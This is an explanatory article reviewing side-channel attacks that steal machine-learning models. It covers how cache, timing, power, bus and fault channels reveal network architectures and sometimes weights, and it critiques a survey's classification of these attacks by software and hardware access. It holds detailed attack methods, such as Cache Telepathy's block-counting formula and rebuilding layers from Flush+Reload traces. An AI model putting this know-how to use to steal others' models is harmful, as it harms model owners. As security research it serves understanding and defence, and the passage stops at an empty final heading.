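# Side-channel attacks that steal machine-learning models, classified by software and hardware access

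## What a model contains and how its computation leaks

A machine-learning model is a program that works from numbers fitted to data rather than rules that somebody wrote. Owners spend heavily on those numbers and on the model's design. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that searching for a good design and settings often costs more than the final training run. Many owners therefore keep the model secret and sell only its answers. Model stealing, also called model extraction, means recovering all or part of such a model without permission. The model under attack is called the target model.

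A side-channel attack steals a model by measuring side effects of its computation, such as how long it runs, which parts of memory it accesses, how much current it draws and what radio signals it gives off. The signals an attacker can measure depend on whether they can run a program on the same computer or hold a probe to the chip. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) sorted side-channel attacks by this difference in access and concluded that software access reveals only a model's architecture.

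### Layers of multiplication and addition

Most of the attacks concern neural networks, which process their input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. In a fully connected layer, every unit (a neuron) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds one further number, the bias. With inputs 2, 1 and 4, weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of 0.1, a neuron computes 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. An activation function then bends the result. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Jagielski and colleagues write the whole layer as

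f(a) = g(Aa + B)

where a is the list of inputs, A holds the weights, B the biases, and g is the activation function.

A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small block of weights (a kernel or filter) across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. A 3×3 filter on a greyscale image therefore has nine weights regardless of image size, while a fully connected layer from a 28×28 image to 100 neurons has 78,400.

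Layer sizes determine how many multiplications the machine performs. Going from 100 neurons to 200 doubles a layer's work, whatever its weights, and increases running time and memory use. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.7 usually doesn't change the amount of work, but it does change the bits that the chip's circuits handle, which very slightly changes the power the chip draws. *Guess My Weight* (2026), a paper on recovering weights from such signals, traces the leakage to this repeated handling of parameters and intermediate results.

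### Four things an attacker may want

A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. The parameters are the learned numbers, mainly weights and biases. Training hyperparameters are settings used only during training, such as the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Behaviour is the mapping from inputs to outputs, which an attacker can imitate without knowing the model's internals. Oliynyk and colleagues class architecture, parameters and training hyperparameters as exact properties, and behaviour as something an attacker copies approximately.

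These targets depend on one another. A list of a million weights is of little use to someone who does not know which layer each belongs to, so parameter attacks either assume a known architecture or recover it along the way. Exact parameters, in a known architecture, bring the behaviour with them. Training hyperparameters can come last of all, as an attack by Wang and Gong shows. Its target is the regularisation strength λ, which sets how heavily training penalises large weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, give the condition it exploits:

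∇L(θ) + λ∇R(θ) = 0

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the error on the training data, R for the penalty, and ∇ for the slope of L or R as the parameters change. At the end of training, the slope of L and λ times the slope of R cancel. For an attacker who has the parameters and can calculate both slopes, λ is the only unknown.

In side-channel papers, "hyperparameters" nearly always means structural hyperparameters, the settings that define the architecture, such as kernel size or neurons per layer. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of physical side-channel attacks on neural networks, uses the word for the variables that configure a network's building blocks. A paper that claims to have "extracted the hyperparameters" through a side channel therefore usually means the architecture, and the claim doesn't imply that the attack recovered λ or the optimiser.

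### From cryptographic keys to neural networks

Zhao and colleagues define a side channel as any observable physical or logical effect that gives information about a model's execution beyond its intended inputs and outputs. The idea comes from cryptography. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, a late-1990s paper by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, distinguishes a cipher as a mathematical object from its implementation on a device. Traditional codebreaking targeted the mathematics, whereas a side-channel attack uses information leaked by the implementation and can succeed against a cipher with no known mathematical weakness.

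The founding example is Kocher's 1996 paper. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* describes a device that raises a number to a secret power, processing the secret one bit at a time and performing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The duration of each multiplication varies a little with the numbers involved. An attacker who knows the first few bits can repeat the device's calculation up to that point, guess the next bit, and predict how long the next step should take for each of many messages. The attacker then subtracts these predictions from the measured times. A correct guess removes real variation, so the remaining times are closer together, while a wrong guess adds variation and spreads them out.

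Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium. With 250 timing measurements per test, the correct guess left the smaller spread in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, about 88 per cent. The attacker can also usually detect a wrong bit and go back to correct it, because later predictions stop matching the measured times.

Attacks using power consumption followed. In June 1998, Kocher (1998) announced that his group had tried power analysis on a large number of smartcards and found every one vulnerable. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, describes how to find secret keys in tamper-resistant devices by measuring their power use.

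Kelsey and colleagues pointed out that a side channel can carry information about the operations a device performs instead of the values it uses. This distinction matters for neural networks because a network's architecture largely describes operations, while its weights are values. A channel that shows only which routines run, and for how long, should therefore reveal the architecture far more readily than the weights. But timing can also depend on values. Some implementations of the cipher IDEA skip a multiplication when one of its inputs is zero, and some neural-network software does the same to save time.

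Networks also differ from keys in scale. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that a cryptographic key is short and of fixed length, while a network may hold millions or billions of parameters whose leakage varies from layer to layer. An attacker also has more room for error with a network, which may still work well with slightly wrong weights, whereas a single wrong bit ruins a key.

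Authors disagree about which attacks count as side-channel attacks. Horváth and colleagues count only passive attacks, in which the attacker observes a device without altering its execution, and put fault attacks, which induce errors in the computation, in a separate class. Mohammadi and colleagues count deliberate interference as an active side-channel attack, and Oliynyk and colleagues list fault attacks in their side-channel table.

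### Stealing by queries alone

The other main way to steal a model is a query attack, in which the attacker uses only the inputs they send and the outputs they receive. The attacker usually trains a substitute model on those outputs. For simple models, the attacker can recover the parameters themselves by treating each output as an equation and solving for them. Oliynyk and colleagues report that this takes one to four queries per parameter for models such as logistic regression, provided the attacker knows the architecture.

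Query attacks work from anywhere, but they cannot determine the exact weights of a ReLU network. Jagielski and colleagues show this by rescaling the weights. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. With weights of 4 and 1.5, the same input becomes 20 and then 30. The two versions give the same output for every input, so no query can tell them apart. An attacker can at best find one of a family of networks that behave identically. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on reverse engineering networks through fault attacks, repeats this result but restricts it to attackers who induce no faults. Measuring the device also avoids the problem, because a device that multiplies by 2 handles different bits from one that multiplies by 4.

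Extraction can also require too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can have. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so with k = 10 a network only thirty neurons wide would need around 10^24 queries. These networks are built to be active on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and real networks are rarely so hard to extract. Jagielski and colleagues also recovered two-layer ReLU networks of 12,500 to 100,000 parameters from high-precision outputs, using between roughly 150,000 and 1.2 million queries according to figures tabulated by Oliynyk and colleagues.

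A side-channel attacker avoids much of this expense but has to get onto the machine or near it. The results also transfer poorly to other devices, because they depend heavily on the device that runs the model. Some attacks combine the two approaches by inferring the architecture from a side channel and then training a substitute with that architecture on query answers.

### Matching candidates to measurements

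Kocher's procedure generalises. The attacker lists possible secrets, predicts the trace that each would leave (a trace being one recorded series of measurements, usually from one run), and keeps the candidates whose predictions fit the observation. Zhao and colleagues express this as a search for the candidate model M′ that minimises

average over inputs x of D( S(M(x)), S(M′(x)) )

where M is the target, S is the side-channel signal a model produces while processing x, and D measures the distance between two signals.

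Suppose a target model takes 24 milliseconds per image. On an identical machine, the attacker times a ten-layer network at 20 milliseconds, and a twelve-layer network and a wider ten-layer network at 24 each. Timing rules out the first network but cannot distinguish the other two. To do that, the attacker needs another channel, perhaps a count of memory reads. Otherwise, the attack ends with a shortlist of candidate networks, as many published attacks do, and whether it counts as a success depends on the length of the list.

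The search is feasible only because the attacker can test a secret in pieces. A thousand 8-bit weights have 256^1000 possible combinations, but testing each weight separately takes 256,000 comparisons. Correlation power analysis, the standard technique for recovering weights, works this way. It requires a signal that depends on one piece at a time, which total running time seldom provides for a network with millions of weights. Noise adds to the difficulty, and Mohammadi and colleagues list variable input sizes, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling among its sources.

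### The parts of the machine

A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. Fetching data from main memory can take tens to hundreds of times longer, so the time an access takes shows whether the data was already in the cache. Programs on one processor often share a cache, so one program's activity can change how long another's memory accesses take.

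Main memory, or RAM, holds the programs and data in use, including any weights that do not fit in the cache. Encryption can hide the contents, but unless the system takes further steps, anyone who can watch the memory can still see which addresses are accessed and how much data moves in and out.

A bus is a set of connections that carries data between components. PCI Express (PCIe) is the bus that usually connects a computer's main processor to its graphics card, and it carries a model's weights to the card.

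A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip with many small processing elements that run in parallel. Its original purpose was processing images, but it suits the multiplications in a neural network equally well. Cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one GPU.

An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs are popular for running networks on small devices, and researchers have studied them closely. Of the 27 physical attacks that Horváth and colleagues list, 13 ran against FPGAs, eight against ordinary processors and six against GPUs.

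### Three standards of success

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which a copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Exact recovery means the copy has the same architecture and weights as the target.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Suppose a target model classifies ten photographs, each showing a cat or a dog, and gets the last two wrong.

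| Model | Photographs it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 and 10 | 80% | – |
| Copy A | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Copy B | 9 and 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Copy C | none | 100% | 80% |

Copy A is as accurate as the target but disagrees with it on four photographs out of ten. Copy C is a better classifier but a less faithful copy, because a faithful copy must also reproduce the target's mistakes. A thief who wants a free replacement for a paid service would choose C, while someone planning to fool the target with doctored images would choose B, since an image that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original.

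Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Copy B agrees with the target on these ten photographs but may differ on an eleventh. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent when it agrees with the target on every possible input. This is still weaker than exact recovery, as the example of the rescaled neuron shows. The usual measure of exact recovery is the difference between each recovered number and the true one.

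If an attack recovers only a model's architecture, even exactly, accuracy and fidelity can't be measured until the attacker fills in the weights, for instance by training the recovered network on the target model's outputs.

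## The classification by access, and its table of results

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber reviewed more than a hundred papers on model stealing and defences against it. Most of the attacks in those papers train a substitute model on answers to queries. The side-channel attacks are more varied, since a single attack often reads several channels. They sort the side-channel attacks first by the attacker's access to the machine, then by channel, what the attacker wants to steal, and target model.

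### Where access fits among an attacker's capabilities

The survey describes every attacker by knowledge, actions and resources. Knowledge covers the target model and its training data. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, one with white-box access knows the architecture and parameters, and one with grey-box access knows something in between, such as the architecture alone. Actions include querying the model, which any user can do, and measuring side channels, which requires software or hardware access to the machine. Resources are mainly the query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can make.

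An attacker's access to the machine describes what they can do there, which is separate from what they already know about the model. Two attackers may run code on the same server while only one knows the target's architecture. Published attacks differ considerably in the prior knowledge they require. A timing attack by Duddu and colleagues needs some of the model's original training data, so the attacker must first work out which examples the owner trained on. The fault attack in *SNIFF*, by Breier and colleagues, assumes a known architecture. The survey's table of side-channel results has no column for prior knowledge, so an attack that starts with a lot of information can look as strong as one that starts with none.

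### Two claims about access

Software access means that the attacker can run code on the machine, or on hardware shared with the target model, but cannot touch or measure the device. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, this lets the attacker use cache and timing channels. Both show what type of operation the machine is performing, and attacks that rely on them "can only extract the architecture of a model".

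Hardware access means that the attacker can probe, measure or physically disturb the device or its connections. It "opens a door for more advanced attacks", as Oliynyk and her co-authors put it, because every computation leaves physical traces. They do not state a general rule that hardware access yields the parameters, but their table supports one, because every attack marked as recovering parameters is a hardware attack.

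One recovery of weights with a probe is enough to show that hardware access can expose a model's parameters, but no number of software attacks that recover architecture can show that software access never will. The table lists architecture as the goal of all five software attacks, so the lack of marks for parameters doesn't mean that anyone in this group tried to recover weights and failed.

A better reason to accept the software claim is that caches and timing reveal which operations a model runs, and these seldom depend on the weights. Software that skips multiplications by zero is an exception. Rakin and colleagues gave a similar reason in *DeepSteal* (2021) for the lack of side channels that extract detailed weights.

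### The results by channel

Each entry in the table names the access, channel, goal and target model, and marks success on architecture and on parameters as full or partial. Cache Telepathy, an attack by Yan and colleagues, is a typical software entry. Its channel is the cache, its targets are the image-recognition networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and it has a partial mark for architecture and none for parameters. Counting the marks by channel gives this summary:

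| Access | Channel | Entries | Architecture | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Timing | 1 | 1 partial | none |
| Software | Cache | 4 | 3 full, 1 partial | none |
| Hardware | Memory | 3 | 1 full, 1 partial | 2 partial |
| Hardware | PCIe bus | 2 | 2 full | 1 full |
| Hardware | Electromagnetic emission or power | 10 | 3 full, 3 partial | 2 full, 7 partial |

The 20 entries come from 19 papers, because DeepSniffer, by Hu and colleagues, appears under both the PCIe bus and electromagnetic emission. For the bus version, Oliynyk and colleagues list the goal as "parameters" but put the tick under architecture. The tick is correct, because their text describes an attack on the architecture.

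A contributor to the blog Computer Architecture Today names CSI NN, Cache Telepathy and DeepSniffer as pioneering works in this field, and all three are in the table. CSI NN, by Batina and colleagues, used electromagnetic emission. It has a full mark for architecture and a partial mark for parameters.

Twelve of the 15 hardware entries have some success in recovering parameters, but only three have full success. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) read unencrypted traffic on the PCIe bus and recovered both the architecture and the parameters of neural networks. The other two are *SNIFF* and an attack by Jap and colleagues that recovered a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model.

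*SNIFF* targets networks that an owner has adapted from an existing one by retraining a few layers. The attacker flips the sign of a number during the computation and works out the unknown parameters from the change in the output. The attack appears under electromagnetic emission because the attacker uses power or electromagnetic signals to time this fault. Since *SNIFF* requires a fault, *Hermes Attack* is the only entry with full success on a neural network's parameters by observation alone.

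### What the marks leave out

A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, such as whether a patient is over 50. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the result. The decision trees in the survey's table of query attacks have between 26 and 318 leaves, while the neural network VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters. Full success on a tree is weak evidence of how an attack would perform on a network of that size, yet the same tick is used for both. Oliynyk and colleagues call decision trees non-parametric in a footnote to the query table, although the side-channel table lists Jap and colleagues as having recovered a tree's parameters.

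The architecture marks are also hard to compare. Hong and colleagues get a full mark for identifying VGG-19 and ResNet-50 from a list of 13 candidates. Yan and colleagues get a partial mark because their attack, Cache Telepathy, ends with a shortlist. Mohammadi and colleagues report that, for VGG-16, it reduced 5.4 trillion possible architectures to 16. That reduction is equivalent to about 38 yes-or-no answers, while picking one candidate from 13 is equivalent to fewer than four, so Cache Telepathy extracted roughly ten times as much information as the attack by Hong and colleagues.

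The partial mark for parameters covers an equally wide range of results. It applies both to CSI NN, which measured a network's parameters through its emissions, and to Li and Merkel's attack, which used power measurements to help train a substitute model. The measurements brought the substitute's weights closer to the target's but did not improve transferability, the share of doctored inputs that fool both models.

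The table gives no error rates, numbers of traces or measurement times, so a reader can't use it to settle these differences. The survey's tables of query attacks do include query budgets and fidelity where the original papers report them. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the gap to the side-channel research itself, whose results they describe as mostly "anecdotal evidence and qualitative claims". The table is a reasonable guide to what researchers have attempted, but it gives little indication of how well an attack would work on another model.

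### Different kinds of hardware access

"Hardware access" covers attackers in very different positions. Reading bus traffic requires connecting equipment to the machine. Recording electromagnetic emissions requires an antenna close to the chip but may not require altering anything. Other attacks require having the device to oneself for a long time. In BarraCUDA, an attack on a small Nvidia computer that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, the researchers placed a probe precisely beside the GPU and recorded about 15 million traces over ten days. A visitor to a server room might hide an antenna but could hardly position a probe that precisely and record for that long.

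Some of the attacks listed under hardware need no physical contact. Dubey and colleagues used power measurements to attack a network on a remote FPGA that several customers shared. *DeepSteal* relies on rowhammer, in which a program disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them. The survey classifies both attacks by the physical nature of the leak, although the attacker's access is through software.

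The table gives both attacks partial marks for parameters. If it sorted them strictly by what the attacker can do, they would move to the software group and count against the claim that software access reveals only the architecture. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing physical attacks, which require direct access to the device, from remote ones, which work entirely through software. Zhao and colleagues use another classification.

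### Who could carry out each attack

Despite these problems, a model's owner can usefully start by asking what access an attack requires, because that determines who could carry it out. The channel alone isn't enough to determine this. For example, timing appears under software access, but Oliynyk and colleagues also list reaction time among the physical traces available to someone with hardware access.

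A cloud tenant rents part of a machine that other customers also use. Tenants can run their own programs but can't physically reach the machine, so they have software access only. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a tenant can attack through caches, timing and GPU sharing without breaking the barriers between customers. Those barriers stop customers from reading each other's data, but they still compete for the same hardware.

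The owner of a device has hardware access to any model inside it. Smart cameras, drones and cars carry models that belong to somebody else, often with little protection against tampering. A buyer can open the device in private, take as long as necessary, and need only one unit if every unit contains the same model. Businesses can also have hardware access when a supplier installs a model on their servers. Zhu and colleagues cite the trend towards such private deployment as a reason leaks from models are becoming more serious.

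Data-centre insiders may have both kinds of access, since an administrator can run privileged software and a technician can open the machine. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt and colleagues argue that customers who use GPUs in the cloud must place enormous trust in providers and their administrators. Trusted execution environments, which use hardware protections to shield a computation from the machine's operator, are meant to reduce that need, but Hunt and colleagues found that the versions proposed for GPUs did not address side channels. They correctly classified images from the ImageNet collection by observing only how long the GPU's routines took. Their attack reveals a user's data rather than the model, so the survey discusses it but omits it from the table.

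A customer who can only send inputs to an online service and read the answers has neither software nor hardware access, and can use only query attacks. An owner who runs a model on dedicated machines can ignore attacks by cloud tenants, but still has to consider insiders.

### Training hyperparameters

The table has columns for architecture and parameters but none for training hyperparameters, such as the optimiser or the regularisation strength, although the survey's classification of query attacks includes them as a goal. In the text, Oliynyk and colleagues mention that some side-channel attacks target "other hyperparameters", without saying which attacks or settings. They also credit *Hermes Attack* with recovering identical hyperparameters as well as the architecture and parameters. These hyperparameters are probably structural, because the attack observes a trained model in use.

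An attacker who observes a trained model running can infer its optimiser and regularisation settings only indirectly, because neither the optimiser nor the regularisation penalty is used to compute an answer. For instance, the attacker can recover the parameters and then apply Wang and Gong's equation for the regularisation strength.

Observing the training itself is more promising. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, changes each weight by a multiple of the slope of the error. Adam, a common alternative, also keeps two running averages for every weight, which takes more memory and arithmetic. The choice of optimiser therefore changes the machine's operations, which a timing or memory channel could in principle detect. Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment, also changes the amount of work. Regularisation strength is harder to detect, because changing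 it from 0.01 to 0.02 alters a value but not the operations.

Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack missing from the survey's table, used a channel that could reveal training settings such as the optimiser. It targets GPUs that run several customers' programs in turn. Each switch between programs, called a context switch, causes a delay that depends partly on what the other program was doing. An attacker who shares the GPU can measure these delays and infer the other program's operations. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Leaky DNN recovered architectural details and layer dimensions, which are all structural. They do not credit it with recovering any training settings, and their classification of side-channel targets lists only architecture, parameters and inputs.

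The attack in the survey that most clearly recovered training hyperparameters used queries. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 candidate networks with different architectures and training settings, which took 40 days on a GPU. They then trained a second model to predict a network's settings, including its optimiser and batch size, from its outputs for selected inputs. The second model's accuracy averaged 80.1 per cent across all the settings, compared with 34.9 per cent for guessing. The method can only identify values that appear among the candidates, so it would miss an unusual optimiser.

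## Software access: reading the architecture from caches and timing

A program that shares a cache with the target model can detect which code the model has just run. The model's layers determine which code runs and how often, so a record of these runs reveals the architecture.

### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

A processor moves memory in and out of its cache in small, fixed-size pieces called lines. Each core usually has small caches of its own, and all the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. A program on one core can therefore observe a target model running on another.

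Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the target to share some memory, usually the code of a software library. Operating systems often share one copy of a library among all the programs that use it. The attacker removes a chosen line of library code from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long the line takes to load again. It loads quickly only if the target has run that code in the meantime, which brings the line back into the cache. By repeating this for several lines, the attacker can record which functions the target called and when.

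Two customers' virtual machines on a cloud server normally hold separate copies of their libraries. They share memory only if the server merges identical copies to save space, a feature called page deduplication. In the 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas described this feature as widespread in public clouds, but in the 2020 published version they reported that most cloud providers disable it for security reasons.

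Prime+Probe works without shared memory. Each line can go into only a small group of places in the cache, called a set. The attacker finds the set that the target's code would use, fills it with their own data, waits, and then times access to that data. A slow access means something has evicted the attacker's data, most likely the target running that code. Prime+Probe is noisier than Flush+Reload, partly because it is hard to predict which line the processor will evict. The attacker may have to fill the set several times before the target's line leaves it.

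### Counting a framework's function calls

Most developers build neural networks with a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which has a separate function for each type of layer. These frameworks are open source, so an attacker can find the functions in the code and watch for calls to them.

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepRecon, an attack that infers the architecture of networks running in TensorFlow. It uses Flush+Reload to count eight kinds of operation, including convolutions, ReLUs and pooling (which shrinks an image by summarising each small area as one number). The attack needs to observe only one run of the network and sends no queries. The counts were wrong by an average of 1.1 out of 62 operations for VGG-19 and 2.3 out of about 170 for ResNet-50.

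The order of the calls helps correct these errors. ResNet-50 consists of two kinds of block, one with four convolutional layers and one with three, so an attacker who knows this can usually fill in a missing call. Hong and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of layers this way, but the method relies on the attacker recognising a familiar family of networks.

They also trained decision trees to identify the target network from its operation counts alone, using 50 observations of each of 13 well-known networks. The trees' average accuracy was 90 per cent, and the best reached 100 per cent. Each tree can output only one of those 13 networks, so it misidentifies any other target.

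DeepRecon can identify a convolutional layer but not the number or size of its filters. However, Hong and colleagues expected the attack to work whatever hardware the network used, because the functions it monitors belong to TensorFlow's core and run on the CPU even when a GPU does the arithmetic.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether the same approach could recover weights. They changed a network's weights and inputs while a software tool recorded which lines of code ran, and found that TensorFlow's matrix multiplication ran the same lines whatever the values. An attacker watching those instructions therefore could not tell one set of weights from another. Although they tested only one version of TensorFlow, the researchers suggested that this is a general limit on cache attacks that observe instructions. They also suggested that getting the weights would amount to reading arbitrary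 memory, a problem *DeepSteal* later approached with rowhammer.

### Measuring matrices by counting blocks

Cache Telepathy recovers the layer sizes that DeepRecon misses. It exploits the way networks multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), which makes up most of their computation. Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so mathematical libraries split them into blocks and multiply one pair of blocks at a time. An attacker who knows the block size can calculate the size of the matrix by counting the blocks.

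The main target was OpenBLAS, an open-source library whose block sizes are public. OpenBLAS multiplies an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix using three nested loops, one for each dimension. It copies each block into a buffer before multiplying, with one function for blocks of the first matrix and another for blocks of the second. Yan and colleagues monitored one address in each function every 2,000 processor cycles. The pattern of calls shows how many times each loop ran.

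A count of blocks gives only a rough size, because the last blocks may be smaller than the rest. OpenBLAS makes the last two equal in size, and the attack estimates that size from how long they take:

m = (b − 2) × P + 2 × (t_small / t_full) × P

Here b is the number of blocks along the dimension, P is the full block size (512 on the test machine), and t_small and t_full are the times for a small and a full block. If the attacker counts five blocks and the last takes three quarters as long as a full one, then m = 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304.

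The attack measures n more precisely because OpenBLAS copies the second matrix in strips only 24 columns wide. Eleven strips would put n between 241 and 264. For a convolutional layer, n is the number of filters, which Yan and colleagues assume is a multiple of 64, so n would be 256.

The formula fails when m or k is no more than twice the block size, because there is no full block to compare with a small one, so the attacker gets a range instead of a single value. This happened for most layers in the middle of ResNet-50.

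### From matrix sizes to layers

To run a convolutional layer as a matrix multiplication, the software copies each patch of the input into a column of one matrix and flattens each filter into a row of another. The input usually has several channels. A colour photograph has red, green and blue channels, and the input to a later layer has one channel for each filter in the previous layer.

Suppose a layer has 3×3 filters and an input of 64 channels. Each patch contains 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers, so the unrolled input has 576 rows. The previous layer's output has 64 rows, one per channel. An attacker who measures both matrices can divide 576 by 64 to get 9, then take the square root to find that the filters are 3×3.

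Yan and colleagues derived similar rules for the other structural hyperparameters. In the table, stride is the distance a filter moves between patches, and padding is a border of zeros around the input.

| Structural hyperparameter | How the attacker finds it |
|---|---|
| Number of convolutional layers | Number of multiplications, divided by the number of images processed together |
| Number of filters | Rows of the filter matrix |
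| Filter width | Square root of (rows of unrolled input ÷ rows of previous output) |
| Padding | Difference in columns between the previous output and the unrolled input, after allowing for filter width |
| Pooling or stride width | Square root of (columns of output ÷ columns of next unrolled input), approximately |
| Neurons in a fully connected layer | Rows of the weight matrix |

These rules can often narrow a range to a single value, because a filter's width must be a whole number. For one ResNet-50 layer, the attack could only place the number of rows in the unrolled input between 68 and 384. It had measured 118 rows in the previous layer's output. A 1×1 filter would give 118 rows and a 2×2 filter 472, so only 1×1 fits the range. The measurement of 118 was slightly off, but not by enough to change the result.

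ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The extra addition lengthens the pause before the next multiplication, and two outputs can be added only if they have the same dimensions. Together these clues revealed the shortcut in the first of ResNet-50's four types of module. In the last two types, the matrices were so small that the pauses were too short to be useful.

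The attack can't distinguish pooling from a longer stride, since both shrink the output equally. It also can't distinguish a 2×4 filter from a 1×8 filter, although nearly all modern networks use square filters. It can easily distinguish ReLU from more complicated activation functions, because those generally call a standard mathematics library that the attacker can watch.

Cache Telepathy, by Yan and colleagues, recovers the dimensions of a network's matrices but none of the weights inside them. Mohammadi and colleagues credit it with recovering both the architecture and the parameters of convolutional networks, but the paper uses "matrix parameters" to mean the dimensions of the matrices.

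### How many candidates remain

Cache Telepathy narrows the possible architectures for VGG-16 to 16 candidates. The starting number is 5.4 × 10^12 in the published paper but more than 10^35 in the preprint.

The preprint and the published version give different figures because they count layers differently. Both allow 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes, or 352 combinations for each convolutional layer. The preprint counts all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and adds the options for its three fully connected layers. The published version counts only the five distinct types of convolutional layer, which gives 352^5, or about 5.4 × 10^12. The smaller figure is fairer because the other layers are repeats. Both figures apply to an attacker who already knows the number and types of layers, and one who doesn't would face more possibilities.

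The published version also tests both cache techniques against a second library, Intel's MKL, whose code is not public. The table gives the number of candidates left in each case.

| Technique and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | over 5.4 × 10^12 | over 6 × 10^46 |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
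| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

MKL handles small matrices in a single loop without first copying them into buffers, and Prime+Probe is too noisy to track this. The preprint had treated Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload as equally accurate and reported results only for Flush+Reload. Of the two, only Prime+Probe works without page deduplication, so in many clouds the choice of library could determine whether the attack is practical.

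To find the right candidate, the attacker trains a network with each remaining architecture and compares it with the target. Yan and colleagues assumed that each candidate takes two days to train on a GPU, at $3 an hour. Training would then cost about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144. With 5.7 × 10^15 candidates, the attack is impractical.

The test conditions made the attack easier. Both programs ran under one operating system on a four-core workstation, and the target network used a single thread. On a busy cloud server, other customers' programs would add noise, and a network spread across several cores would leave a more complicated trace.

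### Rebuilding an unfamiliar network

An architecture is most worth stealing when it is new, but DeepRecon works only on familiar designs. In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (2020), Hong, Davinroy and colleagues later tried to reconstruct networks without knowing which design family they belonged to. NAS stands for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many designs to find a good one.

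The attack uses Flush+Reload to record the sequence of operations in one run of the target and how long each takes. The sequence alone is ambiguous when a network has branches. For example, an addition combines two earlier results, so it shows where a branch ends but not where it began. The attacker therefore lists every arrangement that could have produced the sequence.

Timing then eliminates most of the candidate architectures. The attacker measures in advance how long layers of different sizes take on the same kind of machine and compares these times with the trace. Sizes also have to agree from one layer to the next, which rules out more candidates. Counts of smaller operations narrow the options further. In one layer, which should have performed one multiplication per channel, the attack counted 143. Channel numbers are usually even, so the likely numbers were 142 and 144, and 144 was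 correct.

Hong and colleagues tested this on two targets. The first was MalConv, a malware detector that prepares its input in an unusual way. Twenty arrangements were consistent with the trace, and timing ruled out all but the correct one. The second was ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image-recognition network found by automated search, for which the same method reduced 180,224 candidates to one. Both reconstructions matched their targets exactly in structure and layer sizes.

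For ProxylessNAS-CPU, however, the attacker needed to know the search space, meaning the kinds of layer and block available to the automated search. Otherwise, there would have been too many candidates to manage. Knowing the search space is a weaker assumption than knowing the family, but the attacker would lack that knowledge if the owner designed new kinds of block.

The reconstruction took 12 hours of processor time, which Hong and colleagues compare with 40,000 GPU hours for an architecture search. The larger figure is for NASNet, a different search that took much more computing time. The reported search for ProxylessNAS took 200 GPU hours, excluding the time spent developing the existing design it started from. The attack still takes much less computing time than the search, but the saving is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

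Hong and colleagues describe their setting as a realistic cloud, with the attacker in a separate virtual machine on the same server. Flush+Reload still needs shared memory, so a provider could block this version of the attack by turning off page deduplication.

Owners can use the same leak to look for stolen architectures. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) monitors the same two OpenBLAS copying functions as Cache Telepathy to check who owns a network's architecture.

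### Matching the whole cache trace

Cache Telepathy and Hong's attacks require the attacker to study the target's software to find which functions to watch. GANRED, by Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, compares overall cache timing instead (University of Maryland, 2020, *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*). The attacker builds a network, records its cache trace and measures how far the trace differs from the target's, then changes the network and repeats the process until the traces match.

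GANRED's name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. GANRED compares its two traces more simply, by taking the square root of their average squared difference. It directly applies the general search for the candidate whose signal best fits the measurements. Liu and Srivastava recovered the exact structures of AlexNet and of VGG networks with 11, 16 and 19 layers. These are all plain sequences of layers without shortcuts, so they are easier targets than ResNet-50 or ProxylessNAS-CPU.

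### Inferring depth from total running time

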